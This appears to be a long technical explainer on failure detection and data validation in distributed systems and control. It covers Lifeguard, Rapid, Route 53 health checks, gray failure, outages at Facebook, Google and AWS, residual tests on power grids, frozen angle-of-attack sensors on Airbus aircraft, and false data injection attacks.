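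Neither property is much use alone. A detector that always suspects every machine is perfectly complete, as Chandra and Toueg point out, and one that never suspects anything is perfectly accurate. Even the weak kind of accuracy is hard to achieve in practice, so they also define "eventual" versions of both kinds, which need to hold only after some unknown point. Two kinds of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes of detector. The eight reduce to four because machines can turn weak completeness into strong by regularly sending each other their lists of suspects. Each machine adds the names it receives to its own list and removes the sender, whose message shows it is still running.

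The weakest class combines weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy. Such a detector may wrongly suspect some working machines forever, yet Chandra and Toueg prove that a group can still use it to reach agreement as long as a majority of the machines work. Their algorithm tolerates the errors because a machine that suspects another only stops waiting for its message and moves on. If the detector keeps violating its completeness or accuracy guarantee, the group may never decide, but no two machines will decide differently.

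A controller that shuts servers down on suspicion has no such protection. Isis, an earlier toolkit for building reliable systems, deliberately forced any wrongly suspected machine to crash. This made the suspicion true, so programs relying on the detector never saw a mistake. Fauconnier and Guerraoui showed that, among detectors that could realistically exist, only a perfect one can solve the basic agreement problems when any number of machines may fail. They think this helps to explain why most reliable distributed systems use a membership service, a program that maintains the official list of working machines and tries to imitate a perfect detector. Losing a healthy machine now and then is acceptable in exchange for a list that everyone can trust. But if the monitor has lost contact with forty healthy servers, the same policy shuts down all forty.

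Most real detectors use a deadline, like the controller's forty seconds. Chandra and Toueg describe a version that lengthens the deadline after each error. If the controller lists server 17 as a suspect and then receives a heartbeat from it, the controller clears the server and allows it more time in future. The extra time applies only to server 17, so a slow controller must make the same mistake about each of the 100 servers before all its deadlines are long enough.

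### Lifeguard

HashiCorp's engineers found that this kind of slow observer caused the false alarms in Consul. In response, Currey, Armon Dadgar and James Phillips made a set of changes called Lifeguard, which adjusts the observer's deadlines for every machine it checks.

Consul's detector follows a published protocol called SWIM, which already let a suspected machine report that it was alive. If B answers neither A nor the machines that A asks to try it, A marks B as suspected and tells the other machines. B can then send round a message that it is alive. But A must read that message before a second deadline passes, and if A is overloaded, the message may still be waiting in its queue.

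Lifeguard gives each machine a counter, from 0 to 8, that estimates how far the machine has fallen behind. A successful check lowers the counter by one, and a failed check raises it by one. The counter also rises by one when the machine has to refute a suspicion that it has failed, since it may have been too slow to answer other machines' checks. The machine multiplies both the time between its checks and the time it waits for a reply by the counter plus one. These are normally one second and half a second, but with the counter at 8 they become nine seconds and 4.5 seconds.

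When machine A's check of machine B fails, either machine could be at fault, so Lifeguard adds a message that helps to show which. If A asks other machines to try B and B does not answer them, they send A a short note reporting this. A still receives these notes if B is dead, but misses them if A itself is overloaded or cut off, and each missing note raises A's counter further.

The deadline for objecting to a suspicion also varies. It starts long and shrinks as other machines report the same suspicion independently:

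$$T = T_{\max} - (T_{\max} - T_{\min})\,\frac{\log(C+1)}{\log(K+1)},$$

where $C$ is the number of independent reports so far and $K$, normally 3, is the number that brings the deadline down to its minimum. With the settings used in the main experiments, a group of 100 machines has a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 60. With no supporting report A waits 60 seconds, with one it waits 35, with two about 20, and with three 10. The reports show that others cannot reach B either, and also that A is reading its incoming messages on time. An isolated machine receives none and keeps waiting the full minute. Finally, any machine that checks a suspected one now mentions the suspicion in the same message, so that the accused can object sooner.

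To test this, Currey and his colleagues ran 128 copies of Consul on one large virtual machine. They paused all message handling in 1 to 32 of the copies for an eighth of a second to 33 seconds, repeating the pauses for at least two minutes. They ran every combination of settings ten times, which came to 4,320 runs for each version of the software. They counted any report that an unpaused copy had failed as a false alarm.

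| Version | All false alarms | False alarms raised by healthy copies |
|---|---|---|
| SWIM | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| With adjustable checks only | 229,574 | 436 |
| With adjustable suspicion deadline only | 10,174 | 89 |
| With early notice to the accused only | 318,935 | 591 |
| All three (Lifeguard) | 5,193 | 25 |

In the SWIM runs, paused copies raised 99.6% of the false alarms, so the observer was nearly always at fault. Lifeguard removed more than 98% of the false alarms, mostly through its adjustable deadline. The median time to detect a real failure rose only from 12.44 to 12.45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from 19.4 to 21.2 seconds.

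Operators can shorten the deadlines to find failures sooner, but this allows more false alarms. The most aggressive setting roughly halved the median detection time and still cut false alarms from healthy copies by about two-thirds. But the total number of false alarms was still 98% of SWIM's, which matters wherever a slow machine can act on its own false alarms. A middle setting detected failures about 17% sooner and still removed 97% of the false alarms.

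These tests paused the copies in lockstep on a single machine, which is more orderly than a real overload. A less controlled trial on 100 separate virtual machines gave similar results. With four machines overloaded, SWIM produced hundreds of false alarms among the healthy ones, while Lifeguard produced none until 32 were overloaded. Currey also said in his talk that the support requests stopped once customers had the new version. This is weak evidence, but it comes from real networks.

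Lifeguard does not determine whether the observer or everyone else has failed. A healthy machine whose peers have nearly all died also misses most of its replies and slows down. Currey accepts this because SWIM picks partners at random, so a machine that gets no answers is much more likely to be cut off than to have picked only dead ones, unless the whole data centre is failing. He suggests that heartbeat-based monitors could make a similar comparison. If five detectors on one machine all stop receiving heartbeats at once, that machine may be at fault.

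### Rapid

With Lifeguard, a single machine can still declare another dead after a long enough wait. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (Suresh, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes a membership service that requires several observers to agree. When the link between two working machines breaks, each reports that the other is unreachable, and according to the paper there is no obvious way to tell from these reports which one is faulty.

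Rapid places all the machines in ten random rings, and in each ring every machine checks the next, so each machine has ten observers. By default, an observer finds a link faulty when at least 40% of its last ten checks have failed. It then broadcasts an alert that it cannot withdraw. Every machine counts the alerts about each of the others and treats one or two as noise, three to eight as unsettled, and nine or ten as firm evidence of failure.

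A machine proposes a change only when at least one count has reached nine and none is still unsettled. It then proposes to remove every machine with a count of nine or more. Suppose a dead switch cuts off ten machines and the alerts about them arrive out of order, so that one machine has nine alerts when another has only five. Rapid waits for the other counts to rise and removes all ten in one decision. A service that acted at once would remove them in several steps and repeat its recovery work each time. If a count stays unsettled for too long, the remaining observers add their own alerts to raise it to nine.

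The machines then compare proposals. If three-quarters of them made the same one, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, they hold a slower vote. This limits the damage a cut-off observer can do. If a broken cable isolates three of the 100 servers, those three may find the other 97 unreachable, but they don't have enough votes to remove them.

Suresh and colleagues tested Rapid with 1,000 processes, comparing it with ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service, and Memberlist, HashiCorp's implementation of SWIM. When ten processes crashed, Rapid removed them in a single step, about ten seconds after Memberlist reacted, while processes under the other two systems recorded several intermediate group sizes. When ten processes instead lost all incoming messages for 20 seconds out of every 40, ZooKeeper did not react, because the processes could still send it heartbeats. Memberlist kept changing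 its list and never removed all ten, while Rapid removed the faulty ones. When ten processes lost 80% of their packets in one direction, only Rapid removed all the faulty processes and no healthy ones.

The harm was clearest in the broken-link case, where Suresh and colleagues cut the connection between one data server and the single server that put a database's transactions in order. The database's original detector repeatedly removed and reinstated the ordering server, pausing work each time, and throughput fell by 32%. With Rapid, no machine triggered enough alerts to become a suspect, and the database kept running without interruption.

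Rapid has a limit on how much can fail at once. The proof that it finds every failed machine holds when the failed fraction $\beta$ satisfies

$$\beta < 1 - \frac{L}{K} - \frac{\lambda}{d}.$$

$L/K$ is the lower threshold divided by the number of observers, which is 3/10, and $\lambda/d$ measures how far the pattern of observers departs from a perfectly even spread. In the experiments, $\lambda/d$ stayed below 0.45, so the guarantee covers failures of up to a quarter of the machines. If more machines fail, too many of the observers may be among them.

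Rapid also does not need to determine whether an unreachable machine is really broken, because it counts any machine that enough observers cannot reach as faulty, even if it is still running. That makes sense for a group whose members need to talk to each other. But a web server that its peers cannot reach may still be serving customers, and Rapid would remove it from the group anyway.

### Route 53's 18% rule

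An operator can test a website more directly by contacting it from outside, as its customers do. Amazon's Route 53 is a Domain Name System (DNS) service, which translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. It also runs health checks, which operators use to steer visitors away from broken servers. According to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*, checkers around the world each contact an endpoint, such as a web server, every 10 or 30 seconds without coordinating with one another. For an ordinary web page, a checker must connect within four seconds and then receive a success code within two more. It changes the endpoint's status only after the endpoint passes or fails a chosen number of checks in a row. Route 53 considers the endpoint healthy if more than 18% of the checkers report that it is.

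The 18% threshold is low because a successful check is better evidence than a failed one. A check succeeds only if the endpoint, the checker and the network between them all work, but a fault in any of them can make it fail. AWS says it chose 18% so that an endpoint would not count as unhealthy merely because network conditions had isolated it from some locations. Suppose 16 checkers are spread evenly across eight locations, and a network fault cuts five locations off from a healthy endpoint. The other six checkers, or 37.5%, can still reach it, so Route 53 keeps it in service, whereas a majority vote would mark it unhealthy. AWS also wanted checkers in more than one region to confirm that the endpoint works. In this example, the two checkers in a single location make up only 12.5%, so they could not keep the endpoint in service by themselves.

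Route 53 counts successes and Rapid counts alerts, but both require a similar level of agreement before declaring a failure. Route 53 needs at least 82% of its checkers to report a failure, and Rapid needs nine observers out of ten. Both can therefore miss partial failures. Route 53 may still rate an endpoint as healthy when three-quarters of the world cannot reach it, and Rapid ignores a machine with two broken links out of ten.

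The vote protects only against faults that affect the checkers separately. A new firewall rule that wrongly classifies the checkers as attackers could block all of them at once, while customers still got through. Adding more checkers would not help, just as adding servers does not protect against a power failure when they all share one circuit.

All the checkers can also wrongly report that an endpoint is healthy, because they run the same test. Route 53's checks do not validate security certificates, which prove a website's identity to a browser. If a site's certificate expires, every checker can report success while visitors see a warning that the site may be unsafe.

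### Gray failure

The expired certificate is a gray failure, which Huang and colleagues define as one where a component looks healthy to its monitor but broken to at least one of its users. The component can look healthy or broken to the monitor, and healthy or broken to its users, which gives four combinations.

| | Users find it working | Users find it broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor finds it healthy** | Normal operation | Gray failure |
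| **Monitor finds it broken** | Early warning, or false alarm | Failure that both can see |

A monitor that loses contact with a working system may raise a false alarm. Gray failure is the reverse error, in which the monitor detects no fault while users are having problems, so the controller does nothing.

Huang and colleagues found that faults such as driver bugs cut some virtual machines off from the network in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure's compute manager did not detect the problem because each virtual machine sent its heartbeats to a program on the same physical computer, which forwarded them over its own working connection. In one case, measurements inside a virtual machine showed its network traffic dropping soon after Azure moved it to another computer, but the compute manager recorded it as unhealthy only while the user was rebooting it.

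Redundancy can make gray failures worse. Large data centres have many core switches, so that traffic can avoid one that stops working, but the network may not route around a switch that silently drops a few packets. If a web request needs answers from $m$ servers and each answer takes a random route through one of $n$ switches, the chance that the request touches a particular switch is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m.$$

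With 20 switches and 100 servers, one bad switch delays 99.4% of requests. Adding switches raises the chance that at least one is bad.

Each error can also lead to the other. Currey notes that the overloaded machines that caused Consul's false alarms were running but impaired, as Huang and colleagues describe, and still looked healthy enough to remain in the group.

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something closer to what users experience. For example, network counters inside the virtual machines would have revealed the lost connections earlier. In a separate storage incident, virtual machines recorded a rise in disk errors before the storage service's own monitor detected a problem. Microsoft has also combined reports of disk failures from many virtual machines and matched them to a map of the network, which often traced the failures to an overloaded storage cluster or a rebooted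 switch. But a cloud provider cannot track how every customer uses its service, and heavy testing adds load to a system that may already be under strain.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. From outside, the first visible symptom was that computers could no longer look up Facebook's addresses. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* explains that the fault had begun with a change to the backbone, the private network connecting Facebook's data centres.

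Facebook (2021) published its own account the next day. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to assess the backbone's capacity, and it took down all the backbone's connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through. The account does not identify the command or the bug, and when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company had nothing to add.

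Facebook answered DNS queries from smaller facilities around the world. Each one announced the addresses of its DNS servers through the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If a facility's DNS servers could not contact the data centres, they withdrew the announcement, because the lost contact suggested that the facility had a bad network connection. This rule is sensible for a local fault, since queries can go to another facility whose connection works. On 4 October every facility lost the backbone at the same time, so they all withdrew their announcements, and Facebook's DNS servers became unreachable although they were still running.

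Facebook's DNS servers followed the same principle as Lifeguard, that a machine that cannot reach anything else should first suspect a fault of its own. Each server decided alone whether to withdraw, using a test that all of them could fail at once, and no minimum number had to stay. A machine running Lifeguard stays in the group and only takes longer to report other machines as failed. Rapid makes isolated machines leave, but only when a majority remains. When every zone is silent, Kubernetes stops removing work from silent machines.

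Keeping the DNS servers reachable would probably not have brought Facebook back, since the data centres' networks were down, but it might have shortened the repair. Facebook's account, as quoted in a post to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2021), gave two reasons why its engineers were slow to restore service. They could not reach the data centres by the usual routes, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages.

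## Detecting observations that cannot be trusted

A monitor that has lost contact can notice a gap in its data, but data can also arrive on time and be wrong. For example, all 100 servers might send heartbeats that include their processor load, while a faulty program fills in the load from yesterday's records. A controller that used those figures would add or remove servers needlessly. Longer deadlines and extra observers would not help, because every message arrives as expected, so the controller also has to test the contents.

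### Five kinds of bad observation

An observation can be missing, stale, frozen, falsely zero, or plausible but wrong. There is a check for each kind, but each check misses some cases.

| Kind | Example | Check that catches it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Server 17 sends no load figure | A deadline based on timestamps, or a signal that must always be present | The program that looks for gaps has stopped too |
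| Stale | The controller reads server 17's load from an hour ago | A timestamp set at the source | The source's clock is wrong, or the data ages between the check and the action |
| Frozen | Server 17 reports 41.7% every ten seconds, each time with a new timestamp | Expected variation | The true value really is steady |
| Falsely zero | Server 17 reports 0% while it answers customers | A lower range limit, or a signal that must always be present | Zero is sometimes correct |
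| Plausible but wrong | Server 17 reports 40% when its load is 90% | Comparison with an independent measurement | The second measurement has the same error |

A timestamp is useful only if the program that takes the measurement sets it. If the controller stamps each reading on arrival, an hour-old reading that was delayed in a queue looks new. Clocks also drift, so some systems number their readings in order, which exposes repeats and gaps without relying on a clock.

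A freshness check can be out of date by the time a program acts on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this started a long outage on 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on, and programs find it through DNS records that AWS updates automatically. One program writes numbered plans for those records, and three copies of another, the DNS Enactor, apply them. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. One Enactor passed this check, but unusual delays kept it retrying while a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The first Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB's main DNS record in one AWS region empty. The automation could not repair the record,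 so staff had to step in. Comparing the plans again in the same step as the write would have prevented the overwriting.

A frozen reading still has a fresh timestamp, so a monitor can detect it only by its lack of change. Suppose a sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the sensor rounds its output to the nearest 0.1. If the true value is constant, ten readings in a row will be identical at most about once in 14,000 tries. With a reading every ten seconds, this could still cause a false alarm about every three days. Twenty identical readings, which take just over three minutes, would almost never occur by chance. The number of identical readings that triggers an alarm has to suit the signal, though, since a count of disk errors may correctly stay at zero for a year.

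Operators can monitor a signal that never stops in normal business, such as the count of customer requests on a busy site. They can also create one by setting an alarm to fire permanently and having a separate service alert staff if it stops. A missing signal does not always mean a failure, because a component may be too new to respond. In the later hours of the AWS outage, health checks failed on healthy machines that had not yet received their network settings.

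### A quota system that read zero

Software easily produces false zeros. A program that adds up an empty list of readings gets zero, and many programs set a variable to zero before the first real value arrives. Zero is a valid number, so it passes checks for missing data.

On 14 December 2020, Gmail, YouTube and many other Google services failed for 47 minutes, according to the times in Google's statement, quoted in The Interface's *Here is what caused the Google outage last week* (2020). The fault was in the User ID Service, which identifies people who log in. Bergen and Grant (2020) reported in *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* that Google had begun moving its tools for this work to a new storage system in October.

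Google's automated quota system sets how much storage each service may use. According to the incident report that SiliconANGLE (2020) quotes, staff registered the User ID Service with a new quota system in October but left parts of the old one in place, and those parts reported the service's usage as 0. A grace period delayed enforcement, but when it expired, the quota system cut the service's allowance. This happened at 11:43 UTC, three minutes before the outage began, according to Google's timeline in GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020). The account database keeps several copies of its data, and the leader, the copy that handles changes, could no longer write. Lookups of users' accounts then failed. Engineers had identified the cause and a possible fix by 12:08.

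Google had safety checks against unplanned quota changes, but *Google explains the cause of the recent YouTube Gmail outage* quotes the company saying that they did not cover a single service with a reported load of zero. A lower limit on the reading would have caught the error, since the database that identifies Google's users cannot be empty. The quota system could also have compared the reading with the previous month's, or checked how much the database was storing. The grace period left weeks for such checks, but it only postponed the action and did not test the reading.

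GitLab, which hosts software projects and stores files with Google, received another misleading signal in the same outage. When uploads failed, Google's storage service returned an error code that means the program should try again. But uploads that had started during the outage could not resume, so the retries made no progress.

### What to assume when a reading is missing

Once a check has found that a reading is missing, the controller has to do its sums without it. The Kubernetes autoscaler adds or removes copies of a program to keep a measurement, such as processor load, near a target. Its basic formula is

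$$\text{copies needed} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{average load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose ten copies are running with a target of 50%, and only eight of them report. The Kubernetes documentation explains that the autoscaler first uses the readings it has to work out whether to add or remove copies. It then fills in the missing readings with whatever value makes the change smaller.

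If the eight report 90%, scaling on their readings alone would give 18 copies. The autoscaler assumes that the two copies that don't report have a load of zero, which lowers the average to 72%, so it runs 15. If the eight report 20%, scaling on their readings alone would give only four copies. The autoscaler then assumes that the two missing copies are on target, at 50%, which raises the average to 26%, so it keeps six.

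The rule makes sense when it is unclear whether the copies that report nothing are idle, overloaded or only out of contact, but it can block a change that the program needs. If six copies report 80% and the other four report nothing, counting those four as zero gives an average of 48%. That is within the default tolerance of 10% around the target, so the autoscaler does nothing, although the six readings alone would have made it scale to 16 copies.

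The rule also applies only to readings that are reported to the autoscaler as missing. If a fault in the telemetry turned all ten readings into zeros, the autoscaler would calculate that the program needed no copies. After a default wait of five minutes, it would cut the program to its configured minimum, which is one copy unless the operator has changed it. A similar error occurred in Google's quota system. Software that collects telemetry should therefore report missing readings as missing and never replace them with a number.

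### An answer in the right form

The same AWS outage also produced wrong answers that looked right. Support Center, the website where AWS customers ask for help, consults a separate subsystem for account information. AWS had designed Support Center to bypass the subsystem if its responses were unsuccessful. On the night of 19 October, Support Center moved to another region as intended, but the subsystem then began to return invalid responses. Support Center accepted them and blocked legitimate users from creating, viewing or updating support cases between 11:48 p.m. and 2:40 a.m. Pacific time. DynamoDB was failing during the same hours, so many customers had reason to seek help.

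The bypass depended on whether the subsystem answered successfully, and it still did during this fault. AWS could test the answers with an account known to be valid. If the subsystem rejects that account, the subsystem is at fault. A sudden jump in blocked users would be another sign, because thousands of customers rarely lose their right to support in the same minute. The summary mentions further measures taken at 2:58 a.m. to prevent a recurrence but does not describe them.

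Google reported a similar fault on the status page for its Workspace office software. Google keeps user account information in a main record and regularly copies it to secondary stores, which other tools read. A faulty code change made the copying job write invalid or empty entries for some users. An independent measurement was already available, since a program could have compared a sample of the copied entries with the main record before other tools used them.

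### The residual test

A monitor that compares several measurements needs a limit on how much disagreement to accept as ordinary error. Power-grid operators have used a statistical test for this for decades. The grid's state consists of the voltage at every junction and the timing of its alternation. Operators estimate this state from meters around the network, many of which measure the power flowing through lines. The test checks how well the meter readings fit the estimate.

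Suppose there are $m$ readings and $n$ unknown quantities, written together as $x$. The measurement model is

$$z_i = h_i(x) + e_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the reading of meter $i$, $h_i(x)$ is the value that the laws of electricity predict for that meter, and $e_i$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The difference between a reading and its predicted value is the residual. The estimator chooses the $x$ that minimises the sum of the weighted squared residuals:

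$$J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\frac{z_i - h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Dividing each residual by $\sigma_i$ gives more weight to precise meters. A residual of 0.3 is ordinary for a meter with a standard deviation of 0.3 but suspicious for one with 0.1.

The minimum of $J$ is the score. It is rarely zero, even when every meter works, because the readings contain random errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the model is linear, the score follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, because fitting the $n$ unknowns uses up $n$ of the original $m$. The operator picks a threshold that the score would exceed only 1% of the time if every meter worked, and treats a higher score as a sign of bad data. If there are only as many meters as unknowns, the estimate usually fits the readings perfectly, so the test cannot detect bad data.

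For example, three instruments might measure how many degrees the cooling water warms up as it passes through the room with the 100 servers. Each has a standard deviation of 0.1. There is one unknown, so $h_i(x) = x$, and the value that minimises $J$ is the average of the three readings. With a little algebra, the score becomes the sum of two squares:

$$J = \left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{z_1 + z_2 - 2z_3}{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}\right)^2.$$

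The true value cancels in both brackets, leaving only the errors. For healthy instruments, the brackets are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1, and the sum of their squares exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. Setting this probability to 1% gives $t = 2\ln 100 \approx 9.21$.

If the water actually warms by 10 degrees, three sets of readings give these results:

| Readings | Estimate | Score | Result with a threshold of 9.21 |
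|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.1, 14.0 | 11.37 | 1,041 | Alarm |
| 10.0, 14.0, 14.1 | 12.70 | 1,094 | Alarm |
| 14.0, 14.1, 13.9 | 14.00 | 2 | Pass |

With one bad instrument, the residuals are −1.37, −1.27 and 2.63. Their squares add up to 10.41, and dividing by 0.01 gives a score of 1,041. The operator can remove the 14.0 reading, which has the largest residual, and run the test again. The other two readings give an estimate of 10.05 and a score of 0.5, well below the threshold of 6.63 for one degree of freedom.

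The same procedure fails when two instruments are bad. The score of 1,094 correctly triggers an alarm, but the only good instrument has the largest residual. Removing it leaves readings of 14.0 and 14.1, which pass with a score of 0.5 and give an estimate four degrees too high. When all three instruments are wrong by the same amount, there is no alarm. Their score of 2 is the same as the score for readings of 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9. Three healthy instruments would score 2 or more about 37% of the time.

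At the 1% threshold, healthy instruments will set off about 86 false alarms a day if a controller runs the test every ten seconds. Requiring three failures in a row would cut this to about one every four months if the errors are independent from one reading to the next. The standard deviation also has to be right. If the true figure is 0.2 and the operator has entered 0.1, healthy instruments fail the test 32% of the time. The test can also miss small faults, because a single instrument has to be off by about 0.37 degrees to reach the threshold when there is no random error.

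### Two frozen sensors

Aircraft makers face the same problem when they combine readings from several sensors. An Airbus A320 has three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers normally stop the pilots from exceeding a limit. Majority voting is a simple way to combine the three readings. It discards a reading that disagrees with the other two, which works if sensors fail one at a time.

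On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The flight was a check of the aircraft's systems before the airline was due to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, staff had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze during the flight. *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, states that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight.

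*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces long extracts from BEA's final report. Two of the aircraft's sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal values for cruising and would have passed a range check. BEA noted that the two had blocked at nearly the same time and at nearly the same angle. The aircraft's own surveillance did not warn the crew. Because the two sensors agreed with each other, they would have outvoted sensor 3, which still worked, in a majority vote.

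Near the end of the flight, the pilots deliberately slowed the aircraft to see whether the automatic protection would activate. It couldn't, because the computers were still receiving an angle of about four degrees. The computers also used the blocked sensors to calculate the speed limits on the pilots' display, which showed where the protection should activate. These limits fell with the aircraft's speed, so the aircraft could never reach them. It slowed past 107 knots, the minimum speed for the check, without any intervention. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots, sensor 3 set off the stall warning, and the pilots lost control while trying to recover.

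Two other signs of the fault were available. The aircraft calculated its weight in two ways, once from the angle of attack and once from its take-off weight minus the fuel it had burned. The results differed, which triggered a message asking the crew to check the weight, but they did not notice it. The second sign was the speed. The Airbus manual calls for a briefing on the expected minimum speeds before the check, and the captain asked for them, but the Air New Zealand pilot replied only that they should slow down until the protection came on. If the crew had had 107 knots in mind, they might have stopped earlier. BEA also found that the crew improvised the check at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus specified 14,000.

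A test for frozen readings might have detected the fault sooner. The sensors stayed still for about 40 minutes while the aircraft climbed to 39,000 feet, turned, and descended to 3,000, so the true angle must have changed many times. Such a test is difficult to design because the angle may barely change during a long, steady cruise, which is when these sensors froze. Ice can also corrupt readings in a way that computers detect, as when the airspeed measurements on Air France flight 447 stopped agreeing in 2009.

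Six years after the Perpignan accident, a flight computer rejected a healthy sensor. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the recorded value from sensor 1 was constant from eight minutes after take-off. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that the first two sensors had frozen and the computer discarded the data from the third because it differed from theirs. The computer did this because its program treated two similar values as correct, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

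The effect was the opposite of the one at Perpignan. The false reading of 4.5 degrees exceeded the 4.2-degree limit at that speed, so the protection came on when it wasn't needed and pushed the nose down. After about a minute of descent, the commander could keep the aircraft level only by holding his control stick two-thirds of the way back. The crew regained normal control by switching off one of the air-data units that fed the computer. Because the third unit was already out of use, this also removed the protection. European regulators then issued an emergency directive with a new procedure for crews.

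A check on each sensor's own behaviour is useful because it does not depend on a vote. Another Airbus model, the A330, needed one after an air-data unit sent out false angle-of-attack spikes on 7 October 2008. The unit did not mark the data as invalid, according to *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure*, from Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* reports that Airbus changed the software to check whether the three values are consistent and whether any one is oscillating. The computer then rejects the unit responsible. An oscillation check would not catch a frozen sensor, which needs a check for too little movement.

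### False data that fits the model

Ice produced matching errors by accident, but an attacker can design them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that someone who knows how a grid's meters relate to its state can change the readings without changing the residuals. They used a simplified linear model of the grid, in which

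$$z = Hx + e.$$

Each row of the matrix $H$ describes how one meter's reading depends on the state. The attacker picks any false shift $c$ in the state and adds $Hc$ to the readings. The estimate then moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the residuals become

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

These are the same residuals as before, so the score is unchanged. The simplest example is the three water instruments, where adding 4 to readings of 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9 gives 14.0, 14.1 and 13.9 and leaves the score at 2. No threshold can catch this, because accurate meters would show the same readings if the water were 4 degrees warmer.

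The attacker also needs access to the right meters. The shift must leave the predicted readings of all other meters unchanged, so that they still fit the false state. If the attacker controls $k$ of the $m$ meters, this gives $m-k$ equations for the $n$ parts of the shift. A suitable shift always exists when there are fewer equations than unknowns, so an attacker with at least $m-n+1$ meters can always succeed. In the water example, that means all three instruments. In a grid, far fewer may be enough, because each reading depends mostly on nearby junctions. To falsify the state at one junction, the attacker needs only the meters that junction affects.

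Such an attack requires detailed knowledge of the grid and access to several meters at once. Real estimators also tend to use nonlinear equations, for which the attack works only approximately, so a large shift would disturb the residuals. A shared failure can produce the same result by accident, for example if one technician calibrates all three water instruments against a reference that reads four degrees high.

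### Protected, independent and physical checks

The first defence is to protect some measurements. If nobody can alter the first water instrument, the attacker cannot shift the estimate without changing the residuals. In a larger system, an operator would need at least $n$ protected meters, chosen so that their readings alone determine the whole state.

The step that decides which reading to discard must also take protection into account. Suppose a protected instrument reads 10.0 and two others give false readings of 14.0 and 14.1. The test raises an alarm, but the protected instrument has the largest residual, so a program that discards the reading with the largest residual keeps the two false ones. Even a protected reading can be wrong, because locks and encryption don't prevent errors caused by ice or bad calibration.

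Independent sources protect better against shared faults. They should differ in how they work, who maintains them and how their data travels. The third angle-of-attack sensor on flight 888T added limited independence because it was on the same aircraft during the same rinse. The weight calculated from the fuel burned was more independent because water in the sensors could not change it.

An independent source can help even if it is fairly crude. Suppose the three water instruments read 14.0, 14.1 and 13.9, and a fourth, of a different make, reads 10.0 with a standard deviation of 1, ten times that of the others. The weighted estimate is 13.99, and the score rises from 2 to about 18, above the 1% threshold of 11.34 for three degrees of freedom. The test now raises an alarm, but the fourth instrument has the largest weighted residual, so automatic removal would again discard the only correct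 reading. It would be safer for the controller to treat all four readings as doubtful and wait for someone to check.

A physical model can act as the independent source when there is no spare instrument. The 100 servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If they draw 42 kilowatts, and one kilogram of water per second carries the heat away, the water should warm by

$$\Delta T = \frac{42}{1 \times 4.2} = 10 \text{ degrees},$$

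where 4.2 is the number of kilojoules needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. A rise of 14 degrees would need 58.8 kilowatts, 40% more than the electricity meter shows. To hide the false reading, an attacker would have to alter the electricity meter or the flow meter as well, and a bad calibration of the water instruments would affect neither. If the flow meter is accurate only to within 5%, the prediction still lies between about 9.5 and 10.5 degrees.

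Similar relations hold for software. The request counts from 100 servers should add up to roughly the number the load balancer sent them, and a server cannot answer a thousand requests a second with a processor load of zero. A limit on the rate of change is another simple model, but a sensor that drifts by 0.001 degrees a minute will stay within the limit and still be 1.4 degrees off after a day.

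All such models assume certain conditions. The water calculation assumes that all the water passes through the server room and that temperatures have settled. If staff open a valve that lets half the water bypass the room, the other half warms by 20 degrees, and three accurate instruments will appear faulty.

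## Learned monitors: one odd input or a change in the whole stream

An engineer who checks the cooling water against a physical model can list the model's assumptions, such as that all the water passes through the server room. A trained monitor also relies on its inputs resembling the data it was trained on. When they don't, its judgements become unreliable, often without an error message.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 metal parts a day. A camera photographs each part, and a trained model scores how unusual the photo looks. One high score may mean a cracked part, which is a local fault. A run of high scores may mean that the supplier has changed the steel, or that new firmware has changed how the camera records light. Statisticians call a change in the whole stream a distribution shift. A monitor that only scores photos one at a time would report a shift as hundreds of cracked parts, and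 a controller would throw them all away.

### Scoring one input

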